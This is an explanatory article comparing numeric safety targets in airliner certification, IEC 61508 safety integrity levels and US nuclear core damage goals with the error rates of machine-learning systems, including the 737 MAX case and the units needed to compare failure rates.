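# Failure-rate targets in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices compared with the reliability of machine learning

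## What a failure rate measures and when two rates can be compared

Engineers who build airliners, nuclear reactors and industrial shutdown systems work to very low numeric limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur. The best-known limit for an airliner is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of internal values using example data. Its developers usually test it on a fixed set of questions or pictures and publish the share it gets wrong, often a few per cent. As companies put neural networks into cars, aircraft and hospitals, these two different kinds of number have started to appear side by side.

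A prominent example is in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies expert committee report on machine learning in physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. The report compares a score of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The 3% error rate on ImageNet is 30 million times as high. The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so the design of the surrounding system has to. Engineers might add fault detectors, radar and laser sensors for when the camera fails, or a network that reports how uncertain it is about each picture. The report's main finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different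 methods, standards and cultures, which need to be reconciled. The report excludes chatbots and covers what was known up to the end of 2024.

The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper, but a better network would not narrow the gap much. Cutting the error from 3% to 0.3% would only reduce the factor of 30 million to 3 million. The larger problem is that the 3% is a share of photographs, while the 10⁻⁹ in the committee's summary has no unit. The factor of 30 million has no meaning until both numbers have the same unit.

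### Units of exposure

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and each industry counts exposure in whatever suits it.

| Unit | What it counts | Where it is common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| per hour | time in operation | aircraft systems, controls that run continuously |
| per demand | occasions when a safety system must act | emergency shutdown |
| per reactor-year | one reactor running for one year | accidents that damage a reactor core |
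| per mile | distance driven | road crashes |
| per input | pictures, scans, questions | tests of trained networks |
| per task | whole jobs, often of many steps | AI agents, which act through tools with little human approval |

Converting a rate from one row to another requires a fact about the system in use, such as how many pictures it handles in an hour. If a camera sends ten pictures a second to a network, the network handles 36,000 an hour, and an error rate of 3% means about 1,080 wrong answers an hour. If every wrong answer were a catastrophe, a limit of one per billion hours would allow roughly three errors in 10¹⁴ pictures, and the network would miss it by a factor of about a trillion. A sensible designer would not let every wrong answer cause a catastrophe. If the system acts only when many pictures in a row agree, a single wrong answer does no harm, and the tolerable error per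 picture can be far higher. The true gap may therefore be much wider or much narrower than 30 million, depending on what has to happen for a wrong answer to cause an accident. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through such a conversion for a warning system on a taxiing aircraft. The limit is first set per flight hour, then converted to a limit per taxi operation and finally per image, with new assumptions at each step.

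Safety systems that sit idle most of the time have a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not act when it is needed. In *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, Lundteigen (2026) multiplies this probability by the rate of demands to get the rate of hazardous events. With a probability of 0.005 and one demand a year, a hazardous event occurs once in 200 years on average. If the same device faced a demand every day, there would be almost two hazardous events a year.

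### From one step to many

Often the conversion wanted is from a single step to a long run of steps. Let each step fail with probability p, and let the steps be independent, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. One step succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

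When np is much smaller than 1, P is very nearly np. For a failure chance of one in a million per step over 1,000 steps, the full formula gives 0.0009995 and np gives 0.001.

The shortcut is inaccurate for larger values of np. An agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps finishes a 100-step job without a failure with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At least one step therefore fails in about 63% of jobs, whereas np gives 100%. To finish 99 jobs in 100 without a failure, the agent would need a failure chance of about one in 10,000 at each step, a hundredth of its current rate.

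Two assumptions carry this result. One is that a single failed step ruins the job, which is false for any system that notices its mistakes and repairs them. The other is independence. If the agent's failures always fell together, on the same unlucky jobs, then 1% per step would mean only 1% of jobs lost. If no job ever contained more than one failure, all of them would fail. The same per-step figure is compatible with anything between these two, and 63% is just the independent case. (The shortcut np never understates P, whatever the dependence, which makes it useful as a cautious bound.)

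### Random failure, systematic failure and the operational profile

Random hardware failures come from physical faults such as wear and occur at unpredictable times. For example, a valve may stick because it has corroded. Systematic failures come from errors in specification or design and recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, a shutdown program may do nothing because its author forgot that a sensor can read below zero. Ron Bell, a former chair of the working group on functional safety at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, draws this distinction in the International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia.

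An engineer can run a thousand identical valves, count how many stick and estimate how likely the next one is to stick, but learns no more from running a thousand copies of a program on the same inputs than from running one. Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, and standards handle them largely through rules about how people specify, write and check the software. According to Pai, aviation guidelines for ordinary software deliberately avoid failure probabilities, and only hardware gets a numeric limit.

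A trained network that has stopped learning belongs on the systematic side. Give it the same picture twice and it returns the same answer twice, right or wrong. It may seem odd, then, to speak of its probability of failure, since nothing in it is left to chance. Pai's answer is that the chance lies in the inputs. List every input x the network could receive. Let w(x) be 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let q(x) be the probability that x turns up in use. Then

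probability of failure = Σ w(x) · q(x)

which is the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. Training fixes w, while q depends on the world. Safety engineers call q the operational profile: the inputs a system meets in real use, with how often each occurs.

A network that always misses a runway sign in dense fog, and never misses one otherwise, would have a failure probability of 0.1% at an airport where one picture in 1,000 shows dense fog. At a foggier airport, where one picture in 20 does, the same network's failure probability would be 5%, fifty times higher. A failure probability therefore depends on both the network and the profile of inputs it receives. The 3% failure probability measured on ImageNet applies to pictures drawn the way ImageNet's were, a mixture no car or aircraft will meet.

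A machine learning system can perform worse when conditions differ from those it was trained on. The National Academies report that a racing drone trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions beat it easily after small changes to the track. Networks trained on scans from one make of MRI machine lose accuracy on scans from another. The mix of inputs can also change while a system stays in the same place, so Pai treats the failure probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. According to the National Academies, traditional machine learning has assumed one unchanging distribution, and its algorithms and theory break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

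### Independence and common causes

Redundancy is the standard way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, but it depends on the parts failing independently. If each of two shutdown channels fails on one demand in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both channels, such as a flooded room, a shared power supply or the same mistake by the same technician, those shared failures alone occur on one demand in 20,000. That is about fifty times the rate calculated by assuming independence, and reducing the channels' separate faults would hardly lower it.

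Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection as independent of the others only if someone can demonstrate that they have no potential for common-cause failure. For hardware, part 6 of the standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) gives a method for including such failures in the calculated probability of failure.

Multiplying failure probabilities is most misleading for software. Two copies of one network fail on exactly the same pictures, so the second copy adds nothing. Two different networks trained on the same data are likely to share some blind spots, though how many has to be measured. Successive frames from a moving camera show nearly the same scene, and Pai accepts that a network's answers to them are not independent. If the network misses a sign in one frame because of glare, it will probably miss it in the next. The National Academies'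 proposal to back up a camera with radar and laser sensors works to the extent that whatever blinds the camera does not affect the other sensors.

### Targets, estimates and records

"Failure rate" can mean a target, an estimate or a record. A target is a chosen limit. An estimate is calculated, usually before the system enters service, from data on its parts and assumptions about how they combine. A record is the number of observed failures divided by exposure. Industrial plants use all three for the same safety function. Lundteigen describes how designers calculate whether a design meets a required level, and how operators then log failures, recalculate, and replace equipment or test it more often if the result is too high.

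The three need not agree. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million sectors (flights from take-off to landing). At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person would have to fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. If the average flight lasted two hours, the risk would be about 55 per billion flight hours, or about 55 times the one-in-a-billion target. This doesn't prove that aircraft makers miss their target, because the record includes fatal accidents with causes other than failed equipment, while the target covers only failures of the aircraft's systems. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that a few million hours without a failure show that the target has been met. On its own, such a record is far too short to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

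In the committee's comparison, the 97.0% is a record accuracy measured on one fixed set of photographs, ImageNet, and the 10⁻⁹ is a target failure rate. No one has measured a safety-critical system as 99.9999999% accurate on a test set like ImageNet.

### The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a widely used general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, lists targets in different units separately. It was first published in 1998, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the most demanding.

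| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column applies to functions that have less than one demand a year on average, and the right-hand column applies to those that have more or that run all the time. The values in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). If a function has one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000, hazardous events occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. These two failure rates, one per demand and one per hour, are the upper limits of SIL 4.

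A SIL sets a numerical target and also determines how strict the rules are for hardware layout, software development and working procedures. Lundteigen explains that these rules are needed because the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data. Lundteigen adds that engineers regard a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand as unrealistic and redesign the system instead of claiming it. Some industries rule out SIL 4, but railway signalling relies on it.

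The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The IEC closed voting on a third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Draft text at BSI, the British standards body, extends the standard to two classes of AI software, with the second class covered only when the standard is used with a further technical specification.

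The main text of the National Academies study gives failure rates "below 10⁻⁹" and cites part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software development. In the table of levels, 10⁻⁹ is the lowest figure on the per-hour scale, at the lower limit of SIL 4, so a rate below it is outside the table. An image error rate of 3% cannot be placed on that scale without knowing how many images there are in an hour and which errors are dangerous. If each image were a demand and each error a failure to act, 3% would fall inside the SIL 1 band on the per-demand scale, a factor of 300 from the SIL 4 band. That would not make the network a SIL 1 device, because the band applies to the whole safety function, including sensors and valves, and the rules on development apply as well. Dividing 3% by 10⁻⁹ gives a factor of 30 million for the same network, and the two factors differ because of the choice of unit.

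## The airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

In airliner certification, the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is only a guideline for showing that a design complies with section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, which covers the equipment and systems of large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, explains how to use the figure in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which also has an appendix on the figure's history.

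### Where the number came from

Before the 1950s, aircraft systems were fairly simple and mostly self-contained, and regulators could write rules about particular parts, such as guards for chain sprockets. According to *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), this approach ended in the early 1960s with automatic landing systems, which had too many connections and dependencies for such rules. Regulators began to specify a level of safety instead, and designers had to show by analysis and test that they had reached it. Concorde's highly complex systems made the change more urgent.

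The FAA gives the British regulators' calculation in three steps:

1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, so all system failures together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, so each may have a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹.

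A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, and is graded by how severe its effects are. Losing all control of pitch is one failure condition, no matter how many faults could cause it.

The first two steps date from the Concorde standard of the 1960s, which capped the total for all catastrophic conditions but set no limit for individual ones. During Concorde's certification, the regulators found it onerous to analyse every hazard to check the total, so they assumed a number of conditions and gave each an equal share. They put that per-condition limit into the general British requirements, and the FAA adopted it in 1982.

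None of the three inputs was a careful measurement. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s and attributes 10% of them to systems, or four per 10 million hours. In that account, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined was a deliberate fourfold improvement, whereas in the FAA's account it matched the existing record. Both accounts use the same 10% share and the same figure of 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions.

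The count of 100 is the least certain input. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who works mainly on cars, recalled it as perhaps 10 in a mailing-list post, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, and doubted that anyone had written it down. The FAA published its appendix about a week later. Koopman also argued that, regardless of the count, 10⁻⁹ could be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is to have no catastrophic failure on any aircraft of a type. Modern types may have more aircraft, flying more hours, with more equipment that can fail that way. The FAA keeps 10⁻⁹ because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

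### From minor to catastrophic

The catastrophic limit is the bottom rung of a ladder on which the permitted probability falls as the effects get worse.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood in words | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | inconvenience | no requirement | no requirement |
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | probable: may happen to each aircraft in its lifetime | about 10⁻³ or less |
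| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | remote: unlikely for any one aircraft, but may happen several times across a number of them | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people other than the pilots badly hurt or killed | extremely remote: a few times in the life of the whole type | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole type | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

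For a popular aircraft, the wording and the numerical limit in the last row don't quite match. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours. A single condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in that time. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would suffer about 30 catastrophes on average.

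Engineers assign the classes early in the design, in a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they judge how bad the result would be if it stopped working or worked wrongly. Most of the later work depends on that judgment. For a major condition, the FAA may accept a good service history on similar equipment, but hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed quantitative analysis.

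### What the limit applies to

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to a single failure condition, not to an airliner's overall crash rate. The original calculation allowed 100 such conditions, for a total of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. That total left out the 90% of severe accidents that the British regulators attributed to other causes. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

Meeting the limit also does not justify a design in which one failure could destroy the aircraft. Designers must assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Even a part with a proven failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour would be unacceptable if its failure alone could cause a crash. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for example when everyone with relevant experience would agree that a failure would not occur, but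 it forbids using probabilities to argue for that exception.

The numerical targets apply only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" causes, such as wear in a bearing. Even for these causes, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is not enough if experience suggests that the failure condition can happen.

The calculation gives an approximate average over a typical flight. Because data on parts are imprecise, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the designer must meet the limit for each flight and may not average the risk over the hours of cruising.

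### How a fault tree produces such a small number

A fault tree starts with one failure condition at the top and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and engineers add their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

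Suppose an aircraft loses all pitch control only if two control channels both fail on the same flight. Each channel fails once in 100,000 flight hours, a flight lasts 2.5 hours, and an automatic test checks both channels before every departure. The chance that a given channel fails during the flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the chance that both fail is the square of that, 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a quarter of the limit. Two ordinary parts therefore give a calculated rate of one system failure in four billion hours, a rate that no one has observed or could observe.

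Small changes to the assumptions have a large effect on this result:

| Assumption | Calculation | Loss of both channels, per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent channels, both checked before every flight | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% of a channel's failures come from a power supply that both channels share | 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Independent channels, but one is a backup checked only every 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 500 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

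The shared power supply raises the calculated failure rate 400-fold, to 100 times the limit. Making the supply a thousand times more reliable would bring the rate down to 10⁻¹⁰, within the limit, but the design would still break the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The FAA treats any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so losing both channels through one power supply counts as one.

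Engineers therefore spend much of their effort checking the assumption that failures are independent. They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that sits close together, and consider outside events, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire, that could damage several systems at once. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every channel. The FAA's list of possible common causes includes a sensor that supplies data to several systems.

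The last row of the table involves a hidden failure, in which the backup may have been broken for weeks before anyone needs it. With a failure rate λ and a time T between checks, the chance that the backup has already failed rises from zero just after a check to about λT just before the next. The average is half of that, a factor derived in MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*. In this row the average is 0.005, but a check before every flight would keep the chance below 0.000025.

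The FAA now limits the probability of such hidden failures separately, even when the product of the two probabilities is small enough. In its worked example, a pair of failures has a combined probability of 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The limit stops a designer from relying on one very reliable part while the other may be broken for a long time.

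### Why software has a level and no failure probability

A fault tree needs a failure rate for each part, but no one has a credible rate for software because its faults are systematic. Two channels running the same faulty program would fail at the same time. Researchers at NASA argued in the early 1990s that no feasible amount of testing could establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Aviation uses development assurance instead. The FAA describes this as planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. For software, the accepted guidelines are DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, based on the class of failure condition that a software malfunction could contribute to: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety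 effect.

Level A sets 71 objectives and level D sets 26. Many of them require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is running, the tests must show that a change in the pressure alone can determine whether the valve opens, and that a change in the pump alone can too. The method suits code that people wrote to meet stated requirements, but not the learned values in a neural network.

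Meeting a level means that the developers did everything it demands, not that the software has a particular failure rate. Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and a safety engineer may not enter 10⁻⁹ for it in a fault tree. The process protects well against code that departs from its requirements and less well against requirements that are wrong, though it includes a check on those too.

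### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air gave a false high reading. A new function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly moving the tail surface to push the nose down. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control.

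The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software met its requirements, so the error came earlier in the process. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reviewed the design in 2019, Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That put the permitted rate at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply either, so the design was allowed to rely on one sensor.

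The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the controls, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway tail surface. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that it had not simulated the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the real flights, the same false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to identify one problem among several alarms. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

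The FAA's method includes no probability of crew error, because the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate how often a crew will make a mistake. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may count the crew's response as certain to succeed, when the real success rate might be 99%. If a fault occurs at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the highest rate permitted for a major condition, and one crew in 100 fails to recover, catastrophes will occur at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. That is 100 times the limit, and the fault tree will not show it.

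### What changed in 2024

Five years after the second crash, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised section 25.1309. The rule now explicitly prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition. It also makes "hazardous" a separate class, whereas the old text had one broad category between minor and catastrophic. Manufacturers must eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical and limit the rest, and the necessary inspections are a formal condition of keeping the aircraft airworthy.

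Most of this came from working groups that the FAA had set up from the 1990s onwards, not from a response to the MAX. The last group reported in 2010. European rules already contained most of the provisions, and manufacturers already followed many of them, so the FAA expected little extra cost. The explicit ban on single failures would not necessarily have stopped MCAS, because it applies only to conditions classified as catastrophic, and Boeing had classified this one as major.

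The changes that most directly address the MAX error are in the advisory circular. Congress passed a certification reform law in 2020, and the FAA revised the circular partly to carry out the law's instruction on documenting failure modes and pilot response times. Where a design relies on the crew, the manufacturer should now verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consult pilots and specialists in human performance, and consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. Complex cases may need a simulator or a test flight. This is a sensible response to the error, but the circular is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The approach also still relies on people correctly predicting, before the aircraft enters service, how surprised pilots will behave.

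Vincent pointed out in 2021 that no systematic process checked whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stayed valid over an aircraft's working life. Engineers might reopen the assessment after an accident, but Vincent argued for continuously comparing its assumptions with flight data.

### What accident rates can show

Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). They had seven fatal accidents the year before. Rates measured over five years are steadier. In Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*, IATA's director general puts the rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016.

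The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, reports different figures for the same year. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 2.2 accidents of all kinds per million departures, compared with IATA's 1.32 per million flights. ICAO's rate for fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million, according to Российская газета's *Авиапроисшествий стало меньше, но количество погибших выросло* (2026). That implies about four fatal accidents, half of IATA's count. The fatal accident record therefore improved sharply by ICAO's count but got slightly worse by IATA's. Fatal accidents are so rare that the rate doubles if one body includes four that the other leaves out.

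IATA's figures allow a rough check on the old total of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for aircraft systems. If an average flight lasts two hours, 38.7 million flights make about 77 million flight hours, and eight fatal accidents come to about one per 10 million hours. That is about the rate British regulators allowed for system failures alone, but it includes accidents from every cause, so aircraft systems as a whole are probably doing better than the 1960s calculation required.

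It is hard to say how much better the systems perform, because the accident rate combines all causes. The crash of an Air India aircraft in June and a collision between an airliner and a helicopter over Washington in January accounted for most of the deaths in 2025, according to Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026). To separate out the systems' share, analysts need to know why each accident happened, but about half of international accident investigations lack a final report, according to Ryan's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (2026).

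The accident record is of almost no help in checking whether any one failure condition meets the limit. If a type flies five million hours a year and one of its catastrophic conditions has a true rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the limit, that condition would occur on average once in 20 years, and a decade without an accident would be unremarkable. The fault in the 737 MAX was discovered within two years of the type's entry into service only because it occurred far more often than that.

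## Reactor core damage limits and the ceiling on reliability claims for software

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts. Engineers call this core damage, and its estimated rate per reactor-year is the core damage frequency. The containment building may still hold the radioactive material in, so US regulators have separate working limits of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴) and one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵). A release is early if it happens before people living nearby can evacuate.

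The core damage limit looks far looser than aviation's 10⁻⁹ partly because it is stated per year rather than per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and it covers everything that can go wrong at a reactor, including earthquakes and operator mistakes. The closest aviation figure is the total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an airliner's systems, which is about nine times the reactor limit.

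### Health objectives and working limits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, adopted its safety goals in a policy statement of 1986. Nuclear plants should bring individuals no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two health objectives turn this into numbers:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
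- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The 0.1% figure is a judgment. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, records the Commission's reasoning that people living or working near a plant would have no special cause for concern at that level. The Commission added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

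Industry guidance for new reactor types, which the NRC endorses, converts the objectives to 5 × 10⁻⁷ prompt deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per person per year. These figures imply background risks of about one in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and one in 500 for fatal cancer.

Calculating either risk requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation, so the NRC uses the two working limits as stand-ins. Its staff chose 10⁻⁵ for large early releases in 1997, using existing risk studies to find the frequency that would meet the prompt-death objective. That frequency meets the objective if a person within a mile has at most a one-in-20 chance of dying in such a release, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the same arithmetic, the core damage limit meets the cancer objective if a core damage accident gives the average person within 10 miles at most a one-in-50 chance of fatal cancer.

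The goals cover deaths but not land contamination. NRC staff pointed out this gap in 1997 and 2000, and again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but the Commission never added a goal for it. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt radiation deaths among the public, so an accident of that kind adds almost nothing to the risk measured by the prompt-death objective.

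### Where one in 10,000 came from

The earliest suggestions were stricter. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, made up of independent experts who advise the regulator, suggested the same figure for an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

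After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee drew up the first full set of trial goals, including a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year on large-scale fuel melts. The committee thought it would be difficult to show with high confidence that a plant did much better, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can make several things fail at once. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that a plant would need good containment as well as good prevention. In 1987 it recommended that fewer than one melt in ten should lead to a large release. Combined with the limit on melts, this gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year on large releases.

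The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, arrived at 10⁻⁴ differently. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to be several decades apart across the expected fleet. The United States now has about 95 power reactors, so if each were exactly at the limit, core damage would occur somewhere in the fleet about once a century.

The Commission included the 10⁻⁴ limit on core damage in draft goals in 1982 and 1983 but dropped it from the final policy statement in 1986. That statement suggested a limit of 10⁻⁶ for a "large release" without defining the term. The staff tried for years to write a definition but gave up in 1993, having found that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1990, the Commission had accepted 10⁻⁴ for core damage as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". In 2001 it declined to issue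 a revised statement containing both working limits, and the 1986 statement, which contains neither, remains unchanged.

### How analysts estimate core damage

No one can measure a rate of 10⁻⁴ at a single reactor, so analysts calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment. The first large study of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The method has six steps:

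1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of grid power, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each event, draw an event tree. It branches wherever a safety function, such as backup power, either works or fails, and each path through the tree is one possible accident.
3. Estimate the probability of each branch, often with fault trees like those used for aircraft, and include operator errors and shared causes.
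4. Multiply along each path, then add up the paths that end in core damage.
5. Follow those paths further to see how often the containment fails, when it fails and how much material escapes.
6. Model the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses, and compare the resulting deaths with the health objectives.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 25 years. Both emergency diesel generators fail in one in 500 of these outages, mostly through shared causes, and in a tenth of those cases no one restores power before the fuel overheats. The rate of core damage from this sequence is 0.04 × 0.002 × 0.1, or 8 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, which is 8% of the working limit. If the containment fails early in one in 20 of these accidents, the sequence adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the rate of large early releases.

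Suppose that a flood high enough to disable the grid connection, the diesels and the batteries together comes once in 2,000 years. No backup remains to lower that frequency, so the flood alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, five times the limit for the whole plant, and more reliable diesels would not help. If the analysts never consider such a flood, or believe that it comes once in a million years, the calculated total will look excellent.

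Analysts give a range for each uncertain input and report the average result. These ranges cannot cover accidents that are missing from the analysts' list. The advisory committee warned in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness", along with poor data and imperfect knowledge of the physics. It also noted that the models described a plant's design much better than how well its staff ran it.

### Why the goals guide rules and do not decide licences

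Because of these uncertainties, the Commission decided in 1990 that numerical risk objectives should not be licensing standards, even though the plants it had sampled met the health objectives by a wide margin. The advisory committee preferred to judge a plant by whether it complied with the regulations, and the regulations by whether the plants built under them, as a group, met the goals.

In practice, the NRC uses the numbers to decide whether a new requirement is worth its cost and whether to approve changes to a plant. An operator whose plant has a calculated core damage frequency above 10⁻⁴ does not lose its licence for that reason alone. Under guidance drafted in 1997, the NRC expects any changes the operator proposes to lower the figure or leave it unchanged. When reactor designers set a target of 10⁻⁵ for new plants, the Commission welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement.

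Two reforms in 2026 have given risk calculations a larger role. The first is Part 53, an optional licensing route that took effect on 29 April and suits reactors with coolants other than ordinary water. Risk assessment largely complemented detailed rules under the older routes but is central to Part 53, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. Applicants must propose "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), written while the rule was still a proposal, called this requirement a departure from earlier practice.

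An applicant must therefore have a risk target but may propose which one to use. Some members of the public asked the NRC to write the health objectives into the rule, and one wanted an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. The NRC (2026) declined, replying that the health objectives were one acceptable approach, that applicants could propose others, and that no single requirement governs whether a plant is "safe enough".

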